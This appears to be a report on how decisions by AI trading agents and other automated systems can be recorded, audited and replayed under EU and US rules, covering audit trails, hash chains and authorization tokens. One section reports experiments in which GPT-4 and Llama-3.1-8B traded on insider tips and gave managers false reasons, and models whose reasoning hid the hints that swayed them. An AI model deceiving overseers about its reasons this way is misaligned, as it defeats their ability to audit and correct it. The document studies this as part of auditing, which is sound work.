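The EU AI Act applies its main duties, including human oversight under Article 14, to uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. Its list of high-risk uses includes some of the decisions above but not others.

| Use of AI | Position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water | Listed |
| Deciding eligibility for essential public benefits and services, including healthcare, or reducing or reclaiming them | Listed, when done by or for a public authority |
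| Emergency triage of patients and dispatch of emergency services | Listed |
| Assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance | Listed |
| Judging a person's creditworthiness | Listed, except to detect fraud |
| Ranking patients for organs | Not named, though a public scheme could count as a healthcare service |
| Refusing a private health insurance claim | Not named |
| Algorithmic trading | Not listed |

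The list applies only to AI, which the Act defines partly by a system's ability to infer how to produce its outputs. The Act's introductory text excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. If the cases above had happened in the EU, the list would probably not have covered the relays in the blackout, Robodebt's averaging or Cigna's list of diagnoses. The liver score is harder to classify because statisticians fitted it to data. A law aimed at AI can therefore miss simple programs that do great harm, which other laws have to cover.

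Grid operators' solar forecasts may also fall outside the rules, since a safety component is something that directly protects the infrastructure or people's safety. An AI system that decided which lines to disconnect in an emergency would be much more likely to count as one.

Amendments adopted in 2026 confirmed the delay that the European Commission had proposed, so the duties for listed uses now start on 2 December 2027. For AI in certain regulated products, including many medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. Systems in use before the relevant date generally come under the duties only if their design changes significantly, but there is a separate deadline for those meant for public authorities. Organizations may therefore run older systems for years without meeting the new requirements.

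The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses omits algorithmic trading, even when an AI agent does the trading. The list's financial entries cover decisions about individuals, such as whether someone can borrow or what they pay for insurance. An order to sell shares is not a decision about a particular person, although a crash can hurt millions of savers. The European Commission can add uses to the list without new legislation, but only if they fall within areas the Act already names and pose comparable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Trading fits none of those areas well, so adding it would probably require new legislation.

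A bank that uses one model to score borrowers and another to trade bonds therefore faces the Act's high-risk duties only for the scoring model. The trading model is still subject to RTS 6 and the rest of EU financial law.

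## The records that financial law already requires

When American share prices crashed on 6 May 2010, nobody held a record of the whole market. Staff of the SEC and the CFTC had to gather records from many exchanges and firms and work out which entries belonged to the same order. They published their reconstruction on 30 September, almost five months after the crash.

The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes the older sources. Brokers had long answered regulators' questions on paper forms called blue sheets. The electronic version, which dates from the late 1980s and is still in use, covers only completed trades. Separate order trails for Nasdaq shares and for options grew out of settlements in 1996 and 2000. To combine these sources, staff had to convert them to one format and match them on shared fields, but some records shared no field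 detailed enough for a reliable match.

Records of completed trades are also a poor guide to a crash because they omit the bids that market makers cancel and the spoofers' orders that never fill.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The SEC proposed a single database 20 days after the crash. In 2012 it adopted Rule 613, which required the exchanges and FINRA to build the database, now called the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). The exchanges and FINRA reported it complete in July 2024. Global Relay's *CAT might not have nine lives* treats the crash as the reason for the CAT, but the proposal came so soon afterward that the SEC was probably already preparing it.

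Brokers and exchanges report to the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) each time they receive, originate, route, change, cancel or execute an order. The CAT covers shares and listed options but not futures, so it would not have contained the E-mini order that set off the 2010 flash crash. Investigators would still have had to get that order's records from the futures exchange and combine them with the CAT data.

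Suppose an American fund's AI trading agent decides to sell 5,000 shares and sends the order to a broker. The broker's execution algorithm sends the first 500 to an exchange. The reports look like this, in simplified form and with invented order numbers.

| Time | Event | Reported by | Order number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:14:05.120 | Broker receives the order for 5,000 shares | Broker | A1 |
| 10:14:05.160 | Broker's algorithm creates an order for 500 | Broker | A2, split from A1 |
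| 10:14:05.180 | Broker sends the 500 to the exchange | Broker | A2, sent as R9 |
| 10:14:05.181 | Exchange receives the order | Exchange | R9 |
| 10:14:05.182 | 300 shares sell at $25.01 | Exchange | R9 |
| 10:14:09.400 | Exchange cancels the other 200 at the broker's request | Exchange | R9 |

The broker and the exchange both report R9, which joins their records. The broker's own reports join A2 to A1. FINRA CAT, the FINRA subsidiary that runs the database, follows these links and gives the whole chain one number. A regulator can then trace the sale of 300 shares back to the fund's order. If the broker reports the wrong routing number, the chain breaks there until someone corrects the error.

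The fund reports nothing to the CAT, because only exchanges and brokers are required to. The chain of records therefore begins when the order reaches the broker, after the agent has made its decision.

Firms must report by 8 a.m. on the next trading day and send corrections by the third trading day. Regulators get raw data by the second trading day and corrected, linked data by the sixth. On that timetable, regulators would have had the linked share and options records of 6 May 2010 by 14 May, but would still have needed time to interpret them.

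Only staff of the SEC, the exchanges and FINRA may use data from the Consolidated Audit Trail, and only for regulation, so an investor who lost money in a crash cannot use it to sue.

### How exact the clocks are

A reviewer can use order numbers to put one order's events in sequence, but needs accurate clocks to establish which of two firms acted first. Under the CAT's rules, an exchange's clock must stay within 100 microseconds (millionths of a second) of official time and a broker's within 50 milliseconds. The tolerance is one second for events that people enter by hand.

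If one broker's clock runs 50 milliseconds fast and another's runs 50 milliseconds slow, their timestamps for the same moment differ by 100 milliseconds. An order stamped 80 milliseconds after another may therefore have come first. The fastest programs react within microseconds, so brokers' timestamps cannot show which program reacted to the other. When both orders reach the same exchange, its single clock shows which arrived first.

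The standards the EU introduced in 2018 are stricter for fast firms. They allow clock errors of up to 100 microseconds for high-frequency traders, one millisecond for other algorithmic traders and one second for trades arranged by telephone. Two high-frequency firms' clocks can therefore differ by at most 200 microseconds, 1/500 of the possible gap between two American brokers' clocks.

Such precision matters less for an AI trading agent that takes several seconds to decide. Even timestamps that only meet the American tolerance for brokers are precise enough to show whether the agent's order came before or after a news report.

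### What the trail costs

In 2016 the SEC expected the Consolidated Audit Trail to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The original 2025 budget exceeded $248 million, and after a series of cuts the 2026 budget is about $156 million. These figures exclude what firms themselves spend on reporting.

The overrun has much to do with the amount of data. The original plan allowed for about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the CAT took in 154 trillion in 2024. At that volume, the 2026 budget comes to about a dollar per million records, compared with almost four dollars in the original estimate. Options quotes are a large part of the growth. Their median daily number rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025.

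In December 2025 the exchanges proposed further savings, which National Law Review's *A Leaner CAT for 2026* (2026) put at $55 million to $73 million a year. In March 2026 the SEC approved amendments that let them delete options market makers' quotes after six months and everything else after three years. Police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao almost five years after the flash crash. If a similar case in shares took that long to surface, the exchanges might already have deleted the CAT's records of it.

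The dispute over who should pay has been harder to settle. The exchanges and FINRA control the budget, while brokers can only advise. FINRA has also complained that four groups of affiliated exchanges held 21 of the 27 votes. A 2023 SEC funding order let the exchanges pass their whole share of the cost on to brokers, but a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025. The court objected that the exchanges could pass on the costs while keeping control of the CAT, and that the SEC had relied on an outdated economic analysis, according to National Law Review's *A CAT-astrophic Funding Model?* (2025). Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025) notes that the ruling left the database intact.

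The SEC approved a temporary replacement in March 2026. For each trade, the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker each pay a third, and the exchange may not pass its third directly to brokers through a new fee. Billing of brokers must end after March 2028. The American Securities Association (ASA), a trade group, and the trading firm Citadel Securities are also challenging this model. SIFMA's *ASA and Citadel Securities v. SEC* (2026) records a brief on whether the court should pause the fees until it rules.

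The new model also has a weakness, because it charges only for completed trades. A firm that posts and cancels 1,000 quotes for each trade puts far more data into the system than one that sends a single order, but it pays no more for that trade. The SEC has asked whether fees should reflect that burden.

### Whether the trail should identify investors

The SEC originally wanted the CAT to identify every customer, but it has gradually reduced the personal data that the CAT collects. In 2020 it stopped requiring Social Security numbers, birth dates and account numbers. In February 2025 it stopped requiring Americans' names, addresses and birth years. An order in January 2026 made these changes permanent, extended them to foreign investors and companies, and let the exchanges delete the information they already held.

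Each customer still has a code. The broker converts the customer's tax number into another value, and a separate system converts that value again, so regulators can follow one customer across several brokers without seeing a name or tax number. If they need the name, they ask the broker through the electronic blue sheets, and the answer can take ten business days. Foreign customers are harder to follow because someone who shows different identity documents to different brokers may get several codes. This could happen with a trader abroad, as Sarao was.

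The ASA has called the CAT "a honeypot of sensitive investor information", a target for hackers and a tool for warrantless surveillance (Randall 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). A lapse in the SEC's handling of sensitive data strengthened the complaint. SEC commissioner Hester Peirce has objected more broadly that people have a right to take part in markets "unwatched absent suspicion of wrongdoing" (quoted in FindKnowDo, *SEC Issues Concept Release to Review CAT and Trade Data Collection*).

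Removing names resolves most of the first objection but not Peirce's, because the CAT still records the trades of people nobody suspects. A code also doesn't guarantee anonymity. Someone with access to the data who knew the date, size and price of a few of a person's trades could probably find that person's code and see the rest of their trades.

Dropping the codes as well would damage investigations much more, because a regulator could no longer tell that sales through ten brokers came from one seller. When the exchanges asked for comments on this idea, groups representing brokers warned that regulators would send them more requests for data. The New York Stock Exchange said it needed the codes to do its job as a regulator.

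On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the CAT. Exchanges and brokers would report largely the same data directly to the SEC, and Congress would pay for the system. The proposal keeps the tolerance of 50 milliseconds for most business clocks and one second for manual events, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Comments are due by 25 January 2027, and the exchanges remain in charge until the SEC adopts a final rule. Citadel, Nasdaq, FINRA and SIFMA, the main trade group for securities firms, had all supported public funding. Public funding would end the argument over fees and make the SEC answer to Congress for the cost, but Congress could also shrink the CAT by cutting its budget.

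### What the EU records

The EU has no equivalent database of orders. Each trading venue must keep the details of every order for five years and give them to its national regulator on request. High-frequency trading firms must keep their own records of every order, including cancelled ones, for the same period. An investigator studying a sell-off in Paris, Frankfurt and Milan must therefore collect records from each venue, as American investigators did in 2010. Standard fields and more accurate clocks make the records easier to combine.

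In the EU, investment firms must report each completed trade to their national regulator by the end of the next working day. The report has one field for the code of the person or algorithm that made the investment decision, and another for the code of the person or algorithm that handled the execution. The first field applies when the firm made the decision itself, for example when trading with its own money. This pair of fields gives the EU a clear advantage over the CAT, which has no equivalent.

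Suppose the AI trading agent belonged to a French firm trading with its own money, and a conventional algorithm executed the sale. The report would give the agent's identifying code for the decision and the other algorithm's for the execution. If the agent later proved faulty, the regulator could search for every trade the firm had reported under the agent's code.

However, each firm makes up its own codes, so a regulator cannot tell from them whether agents at 20 firms run on the same language model. Each code also identifies a set of program code or a trading strategy, not a model version, so a firm might keep the same one after its supplier updates the model.

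When a person and a program both took part, the firm must also decide which to name. For execution, it names whichever was primarily responsible, using criteria set beforehand. If a trader approves an agent's proposal after looking at it for nine seconds, the firm might name the trader as the decision-maker. The report would then not show that an agent was involved, and the trader could end up in what Elish called a moral crumple zone.

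### Keeping records from being altered

SEC Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep electronic records either in storage that nobody can overwrite or erase, or in a system that logs every alteration and deletion. The second option, added in 2022, must record the time of each change and the identity of anyone responsible, and must let a reviewer recreate the original. Brokers must keep order tickets for at least three years and their main trading ledgers for six.

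Suppose the broker's ticket shows the fund's order for 5,000 shares, and the next day an employee changes the figure to 500 to hide a mistake. The first kind of storage keeps the original ticket even if the employee adds a new version. The second kind may display 500, but its log must show the original 5,000, when it was changed and who changed it. This log is tamper-evident, meaning that a reviewer can detect any later change or deletion.

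Neither method ensures that the original entry is accurate. If the employee had typed 500 at the start, the system would have preserved the error. The best protection against that is a separate record kept by someone else. In this example, the exchanges' own records of the sales would add up to more than 500 shares.

The rule applies to brokers and the kinds of records the SEC requires them to keep. It was not written for AI agents and has no category for the stored context or model settings behind a decision.

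### Logs under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act bases its record-keeping rules on the AI system rather than the transaction. Article 12 requires a high-risk AI system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people to spot risks and substantial changes, and to monitor the system in use. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, the logs must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked it. The article lists no specific contents for other systems, so their providers have more freedom to choose what to log.

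Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organizations that use the systems. Banks and other financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires.

A firm that runs a trading agent must keep detailed records of the agent's orders, but Article 12 does not require it to log how the agent decided on them, because the high-risk list leaves out algorithmic trading. With a benefits system, an agency may not keep the logs long enough. An agency that kept them for only six months could not have used them to explain a Robodebt notice about payments from years before. The phrase "suited to the system's purpose" might require it to keep them longer, but the Act does not say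 how long.

### What a reviewer can learn about one order

Suppose regulators want to know why the agent sold 5,000 shares. They would learn the following from the records in the two versions of the example.

| Question | American fund | French firm |
|---|---|---|
| What did it order, and what sold? | Yes, from order to sale | Yes, but order and trade records are in different places |
| When? | To within 50 milliseconds at the broker and 100 microseconds at the exchange | To within a millisecond, or 100 microseconds for a high-frequency firm |
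| For whom? | A customer code, and a name on request | The firm itself, by name |
| Which algorithm or person decided? | No standard field | A code for the decision and another for the execution |
| Which version of the model was running? | No | Not necessarily |
| What had the agent read? | No | No |
| Why did it sell? | No | No |

American fund managers registered as investment advisers must also record who recommended each order and who placed it. The rule covers people connected with the firm, so the record may name an AI agent's supervisor but include nothing about the agent.

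The order records for a 5,000-share sale would look identical whether the sale came from an agent that acted on a false report, an agent that misread a true one, or a fund that needed cash to repay investors. Regulators could still guess at some causes. If 40 funds sold the same share within ten seconds of a headline, for example, the headline is a likely cause.

Order records don't show why a trader sold. Investigators could question a human trader and read old e-mails, or read the instructions of a fixed-rule algorithm such as the one Waddell & Reed used in 2010. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* that investigators can't read an AI agent's logic in the same way, because nobody has written it down. An order trail still shows what the agent ordered, but investigators need separate records of its inputs, memory, settings and authorization to learn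 why.

### The gap in American guidance

In its 2011 guidance SR 11-7, long before American bank supervisors had to consider AI agents, the Federal Reserve told banks to check that a model's design was sound, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with what happened. Staff independent of the developers were supposed to do the checking. That work creates records of what a model is for, how the bank tested it and where it fails, which order trails lack.

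SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7 as model-risk guidance for banks in April 2026. According to Ren and colleagues, the new guidance and a parallel bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, describe generative and agentic AI as novel and rapidly evolving and exclude both. The guidance therefore covers a statistical model that forecasts trading volume, but not a language model that decides what to sell.

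There is a case for leaving agents out, because the older approach assumes that an approved model will keep giving the same answer to the same inputs until the bank changes it. An agent may give different answers on two runs, and its supplier may update the underlying model without the bank's involvement. If supervisors had extended the old tests to agents, they might have created a lot of paperwork without gaining much assurance.

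Other laws still apply to agents despite the exclusion. A broker's orders still go into the CAT, and its pre-trade controls and record-keeping duties apply whatever kind of program made the decision. Guidance for banks would not have covered most hedge funds anyway. But bank examiners have lost a common starting point for asking what an agent's owner should have tested and written down, and each bank has to decide for itself which records of the agent's inputs, settings and approvals to keep.

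## What it takes to reconstruct an AI system's decision

The American fund's order trail began at 10:14:05, after its AI trading agent had already decided to sell 5,000 shares. A decision record covers the decision itself: the inputs, the model version, the stored context, the authorization, any human intervention and the outcome. The record is adequate if an outsider can establish from it alone what information the system had, what it did, who authorized the action and whether the system would do the same again.

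Ren and colleagues list ten signals, or kinds of evidence, that a reviewer needs. The table lists them from most to least often recorded in published studies of trading agents. The invented examples assume the shares were in Halden, an imaginary port operator.

| Signal | What a reviewer can learn | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and confidence | Why the agent claimed to act | "Halden has lost its largest customer", 90% confident |
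| Time-stamped inputs | Which data the agent had, and from where | A headline that arrived at 10:13:40 |
| Model version and configuration | Exactly what was running | The model, its instructions and its settings |
| Messages between agents | Which agent passed on a belief or task | A warning about ports, sent to the fund's risk agent |
| Evaluation over time | Whether past confidence was justified | Six in ten earlier "90%" calls proved right |
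| State and memory | What the agent had stored, and which decisions used it | A note reading "Halden outlook negative" |
| Order linked to intent | The purpose and authorization behind the order | A proposal to sell 5,000 shares, checked against the fund's limits |
| Human intervention | Who approved or overruled the agent | A manager's approval at 10:14:04 |
| External records | What happened, from a source the agent cannot change | A broker's statement showing 4,800 shares sold |
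| Identical-input replay | Whether the decision repeats | A sale in 19 of 20 reruns |

The inputs, stored notes and messages show what information the agent had. The approvals and the order's link to its purpose show who authorized the sale, and the broker's statement shows what happened. In this example, the statement also shows that the agent's count of its shares is wrong by 200.

Ren and colleagues treat five of the signals as the minimum for reconstructing a decision: time-stamped inputs, reasoning, the link from order to intent, the model version and configuration, and human intervention. None of the studies they reviewed recorded more than three. One person classified the studies, often from summaries, so some classifications may change. Firms may keep better records than researchers publish, but nobody has yet shown publicly that a complete record of an AI agent's trade works.

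### The agent's own explanation

Asking an agent why it sold is quick, but the model answers by generating new text, and nothing guarantees that this text reflects the computation that produced the trade. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, which is called a chain of thought. This text is produced closer to the decision, but it can also omit whatever changed the decision.

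In the best-known example, from 2023, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn had GPT-4 play an investment manager in a simulated company. They put the model under pressure to perform, gave it an insider tip and later had it report its trade to a fictional manager. According to Ren and colleagues' summary, GPT-4 traded on the tip in most runs and usually hid the real reason. The strongest instruction against illegal trading brought the rate of insider trading close to zero but did not eliminate it.

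*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) objects that the researchers gave the model a story to continue, so the result does not prove that the model intended to deceive. That is a fair point about the model's psychology, but it matters little to an auditor because the report was false either way.

Later models have produced similar accounts. *When Agents Collude* (2026) includes a transcript in which Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, trades on a tip and plans to attribute the trade to "additional analysis". When the manager asks about the trade, the model says the profit was luck. One transcript cannot show how often models give such false explanations.

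In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, added hints, and checked whether the models' written reasoning acknowledged the hints that changed their answers. The worst model acknowledged the hint in 39.7 percent of those cases and the best in 89.9 percent. Outright lying is less common than omission, but *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier work in which models wrote that they saw no hint while their answers depended on one.

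Financial tasks differ from exam questions, but they also contain hints that can sway a model. Ren and colleagues cite a study in which models largely copied whatever analyst's rating appeared in a company report, even a fake one. If an agent's explanations named the decisive input nine times out of ten, a reviewer who relied on them for 200 trades would still misidentify that input in about 20.

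Researchers disagree about whether to log a model's reasoning. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a logging system that leaves it out because it varies between models, may expose trade secrets, and may be covered by a supplier's contract that forbids customers to log it. But reviewers can identify the false report in the Llama case only because the transcript includes the model's private reasoning. Where a firm can lawfully keep the reasoning, it seems better to keep it and label it as a claim. If the agent writes that it sold because of a headline, a reviewer can check whether the headline arrived before the sale, whether the publisher ever issued it, and whether the agent still sells when the headline is removed.

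### Running the decision again

That last check uses replay, which means rerunning a system on the recorded inputs to see whether it makes the same decision. A fixed-rule algorithm normally will, provided the firm has kept the code, settings and data, but a language model may not, because it usually generates each word partly at random.

Ren and colleagues report that frontier models repeated their decisions 50 to 96 percent of the time on identical inputs, a range taken from an earlier version of a study by an IBM researcher. The current version, *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026), drops one of the three tasks because its data were inconsistent. The remaining two, sorting alerts about suspicious transactions and handling errors in financial data, don't involve trading. Models running on their suppliers' computers made the same decision in all three runs in 64 to 94 percent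 of cases, depending on the model and task, but looked things up in the same order in only 20 to 70 percent.

Newer models repeat their decisions fairly consistently but still reach them in different ways. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times per case on the same two tasks in July 2026. On average, 94 to 95 percent of a case's runs gave its most common decision. This measure is more lenient, since a case still scores 67 percent when one of its three runs differs. It implies that all three decisions matched in at least 83 percent of cases. Agreement fell to between 45 and 52 percent when the comparison also covered every lookup, including its search terms and result.

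Some of those differences are harmless, such as two lookups in a different order, but others change the evidence behind the decision. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 used the same four tools in the same order in all three runs and passed the problem to a person each time. But its search terms found no earlier cases in the first run, while in the other two they found a summary of 50 earlier cases. An auditor who compared only the decisions would have missed this difference.

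A single failed replay proves very little. If an agent makes the recorded decision 80 percent of the time, one replay in five will fail even when nothing has changed. The mismatch could also come from a changed model, a changed input or a false record. Twenty reruns provide stronger evidence, but the reviewer needs to know how often the agent makes that decision. If the rate is supposedly 80 percent and none of the reruns reproduces the decision, something about the system or the record has almost certainly changed, though the reruns do not show what. An agent that makes the decision only 5 percent of the time, however, has a 36 percent chance of not repeating it in 20 attempts, so the original record may be genuine.

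Reconstructing a decision is harder when suppliers update the models they host, sometimes without notice. A firm that recorded the exact version can at least tell that it is testing a different one. If the supplier has retired the old version, the firm can no longer replay the decision properly. The replacement may have learned from its training data what happened to the market afterwards, which makes it a poor substitute for the original model, which didn't have that information.

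The record also has to show what actually happened. In Khatchadourian's first study, the logs for Claude listed a temperature of zero, the setting that removes most of the randomness. But the requests had left the setting out, so the models ran at the supplier's default temperature. And when the software could not find a decision in a model's answer, it filled in a default decision that looked the same in the log as a real one.

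A successful replay does not show that the decision was sound, because a system can repeat the same mistake every time. Ren and colleagues report that in the earlier version of Khatchadourian's study, small models repeated their outputs almost perfectly but were right only 20 to 42 percent of the time.

### Making changes visible

A reviewer also needs to know that nobody has edited the record since the event. Tamper-evident logs usually rely on a hash function, which turns any data into a short code. The same data always give the same code, and nobody knows a practical way to find different data that give the same one. In a hash chain, the code for each record also depends on the code before it:

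*h*(*i*) = *H*(*h*(*i* − 1), record *i*).

Here *H* is the hash function, *h*(*i*) is the code stored with record *i*, and *h*(0) is a fixed starting value. Suppose the log of the Halden sale has three records, and an employee later changes the second record from 5,000 shares to 500. The codes below are invented, and real ones are much longer.

| Record | Code stored at the time | Code recalculated after the change |
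|---|---|---|
| 1. Headline arrives | 8c1f | 8c1f |
| 2. Agent proposes to sell 5,000 shares | 27ad | e903 |
| 3. Manager approves | b65e | 14d8 |

A reviewer who recalculates the second code gets e903 instead of 27ad and knows that something has changed. The employee could replace the stored code with e903, but then the third code would be wrong. If the employee replaces that as well, the log looks consistent again. The fund therefore needs to give the latest code, b65e, to someone outside its control, such as a regulator or an exchange, whose copy the employee cannot change.

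Checking a chain this way requires going through every record, which is slow for a large log and may show the reviewer records they should not see. A Merkle tree avoids both problems. The software hashes every record, combines the codes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one code, the root, is left. With eight records, a fund can prove that record 3 belongs to the log by supplying three codes: the one for record 4, the one for records 1 and 2 together, and the one for records 5 to 8. The reviewer combines them with record 3 and checks that the result matches the root the fund published earlier.

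Each doubling of the log adds one code to the proof, so 20 codes can prove that one record among 1,048,576 belongs to the log without revealing the others. At 32 bytes each, a common length, the codes take up 640 bytes.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with logs of 10,000 events to test what each layer of protection would detect. A hash chain alone revealed edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions they tried, but missed those at the last record because no later hash depended on it. Adding Merkle trees revealed those as well. If an operator kept two complete versions of the log and showed different ones to different people, only a Merkle root published outside the firm, in this case on a public blockchain, exposed the deception.

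As with brokers' electronic records, none of this shows that an entry was true when written or that the log is complete. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their recorder cannot detect an action that bypassed it, and that nobody can trust entries written after an intruder has taken over the computer.

In a separate test for *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian deleted the first lookup from the record of each of 48 runs of a simple accounting task. Records of repeated runs still agreed perfectly with one another, and a format check found nothing wrong. A check for lookups that the task required caught half of the omissions. Comparing the records with a second set, which other software had made as each lookup finished, caught all 48.

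### Three designs and the speeds they suit

Some designs create the evidence as the decision is made. In the design from *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026), an agent can propose a transaction but not carry it out. Separate fixed-rule software checks the proposal against the firm's limits, policies and approvals, then issues a single-use token for exactly that transaction. An agent with a token to sell 5,000 Halden shares cannot use it to sell 50,000 or to repeat the sale.

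Gong and colleagues tested three arrangements against 36 invented attacks. When the agent had direct access, all 36 succeeded. When the surrounding software checked the rules but did not tie its approval to the exact transaction, 20 succeeded, including reused approvals and payments redirected after the check. The token design blocked all 36. All three arrangements accepted the eight legitimate transactions. The test did not involve a live language model, and a compulsory check should block the attacks it was built to stop, so the result shows that the mechanism works but not how often it would prevent losses at a real firm. A drawback of the design is that if the checking software fails, trading stops until staff switch to a manual procedure prepared in advance.

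Bindschaedler and colleagues' flight recorder, named after the device in aircraft, stores eight facts about each action: the proposed action, the rules applied to it, any human approval, what actually ran, what changed as a result, the information used, the software version and any other agent that delegated the task. Recording an event typically takes about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, though about one event in a hundred takes far longer because the recorder is closing a batch. Storing the facts in separate fields also makes the log easier to search. In one simulated incident, a text search for safety checks in an ordinary log returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned only the relevant entry.

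Both designs assume that the firm runs the agent it claims to run. An investor may want proof, because a firm could place a trade by hand and credit it to its AI. In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) built a trading agent that attaches a verifiable execution trace to every decision. The trace proves that the market data and the model's answer came from the declared sources. They tried two methods for the model's answer. One sends the agent's messages to and from the model through a sealed area of a computer chip, which certifies what passed through it. The other has an outside notary take part in the encrypted connection and certify the contents without being able to read them.

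A decision took 4.2 seconds on average with the chip and 5.8 seconds with the notary. The firm can still delay a decision or show investors only the decisions that make it look good. The design also relies on what the model's supplier reports, so it would not reveal an update the supplier didn't announce.

| System | Time available | What fits |
|---|---|---|
| Market maker's quoting program | Millionths of a second | Saving the code and the market data, and logging after the quote has gone out |
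| Execution algorithm sending an order every second | Up to a second | A flight recorder, and one token for the whole instruction |
| AI trading agent | Seconds to minutes | A flight recorder and tokens, and a trace if a few seconds' delay is acceptable |
| Monthly portfolio review, care or benefit decision | Hours to weeks | All three |

The fastest programs leave less time for recording, but most follow fixed rules that an investigator can rerun from saved code and data. Slower AI agents are harder to replay, although there is more time to record what they do.

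### Following one false headline

Suppose Halden denies on Friday that it has lost its largest customer. The share price jumps, and the fund finds it sold 5,000 shares too cheaply on Monday. The fund's decision records for the week contain these entries, each linked to what the agent read.

| Entry | Day | Event | What the agent read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday | Headline arrives | – |
| 2 | Monday | Agent stores the note "Halden outlook negative" | 1 |
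| 3 | Monday | Agent sells 5,000 Halden shares | 1 |
| 4 | Monday | Agent buys government bonds | Interest-rate data |
| 5 | Tuesday | Agent sells 2,000 shares in a shipping company | 2, and freight prices |
| 6 | Wednesday | Agent warns the risk agent about ports | 2 |
| 7 | Wednesday | Risk agent halves the limit on port shares | 6 |
| 8 | Thursday | New limit blocks a purchase of another port's shares | 7 |
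| 9 | Thursday | Agent decides not to buy Halden shares back | 2 |

The reviewer starts with the loss-making sale, entry 3, and follows the link back to the headline. The publisher's archive contains no such story, so somebody altered the feed or invented the item. The reviewer then works forward and finds that the note, the warning, the lower limit and entries 5, 8 and 9 all resulted from the headline. The bond purchase did not result from it, so the fund can leave that purchase alone.

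Entries 8 and 9 would be missing from an order trail because no order reached the broker, but what they record may still have cost the fund money. If the reviewer corrected only Monday's sale, the note and the lower limit would keep distorting decisions the following week.

The links show what the agent read, but not whether it affected the agent's decisions. To find out, the reviewer can rerun each decision with and without the false item. If the agent sells Halden in 19 of 20 reruns with the headline and in 1 of 20 without it, the headline clearly caused that sale. If it sells the shipping shares in 17 of 20 reruns with the note and 16 without, freight prices were probably enough to prompt the sale.

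Real agents can also read information without relying on it. In one experiment that Ren and colleagues describe, 69 percent of fake news items reached an agent's decision, but only 26.7 percent changed the trade. In another, the median loss from a successful attack on a team of trading agents was zero. A fund that investigates only when it loses money would therefore miss many corrupted decisions.

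It is also hard to trace a fault to its source when several agents are involved. On a test of failed multi-agent tasks outside finance, the best automatic method identified the responsible agent in 53.5 percent of cases and the decisive step in only 14.2 percent. Explicit links between entries should help, but Ren and colleagues found no study that planted a fault in a trading agent's memory and measured whether a reviewer could find every decision it had affected.

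### Reasons for the person affected

The same record can also be used for decisions about care or benefits. The fund wants to know what went wrong with its agent, while a patient or claimant wants to know why they were refused and what they can do about it.

Gong and colleagues note that explaining why a system was allowed to act does not necessarily explain the decision itself. For example, a program might predict that a patient with a broken hip will need 14 days in a nursing home. A clinician agrees, and the insurer stops paying on day 15. The log may show that the program was an approved version and that the clinician had the authority to sign. An auditor would find that useful, but the patient could not learn from it why 14 days was considered enough for her hip.

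To give the patient a reason she could use, the insurer could tell her that it expected her to manage stairs by day 14, based on an assessment on 3 March. She could reply that she fell on 9 March and nobody has assessed her since. The insurer could then rerun the prediction with a new assessment, and might get 24 days instead of 14. The clinician would still have to judge whether she needs the care.

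To write that reason, the insurer needs to have recorded the inputs with their dates, the prediction, the documents the clinician opened and the rule that connected the prediction to the payment. A language model could turn those entries into plain English, but it could also produce a false reason that is more convincing than the real one. The explanation should follow Ren and colleagues' rule for trading agents, which requires every statement to point to the record that supports it.

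Australia's Robodebt scheme shows the value and the limits of such a record. If a log had marked each fortnightly income figure as "annual income divided by 26", claimants would have known exactly what to dispute. Officials could also have searched for everyone whose debt was based on that method, just as the fund searched for every decision based on the headline. But a replay would have reproduced the same debts every time, because the program applied the same unlawful method to the same data. Even a perfect record helps people challenge an unlawful rule only if someone with the power to act reads it.

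### Cost, secrecy and readers

Storage is cheap for most AI agents. An agent that makes 1,000 decisions a day and reads 300 kilobytes of text for each generates about 75 gigabytes in a year of 250 trading days, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing the roots on a low-cost blockchain would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events, in batches of 100. For a market maker that changes its quotes 100 million times a day, the same method would produce about 51 gigabytes and cost $2,300 each day. Larger batches would cost less but leave a larger number of recent events unprotected if somebody broke in.

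Secrecy is a bigger obstacle, because a decision record contains the fund's instructions to its agent, which may be its most valuable property. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt every event with its own key, so a firm can show an auditor three of 1,000 events and keep the rest secret. This works only while the firm chooses what to reveal, since a court that obtained the key for a whole batch could read everything in it.

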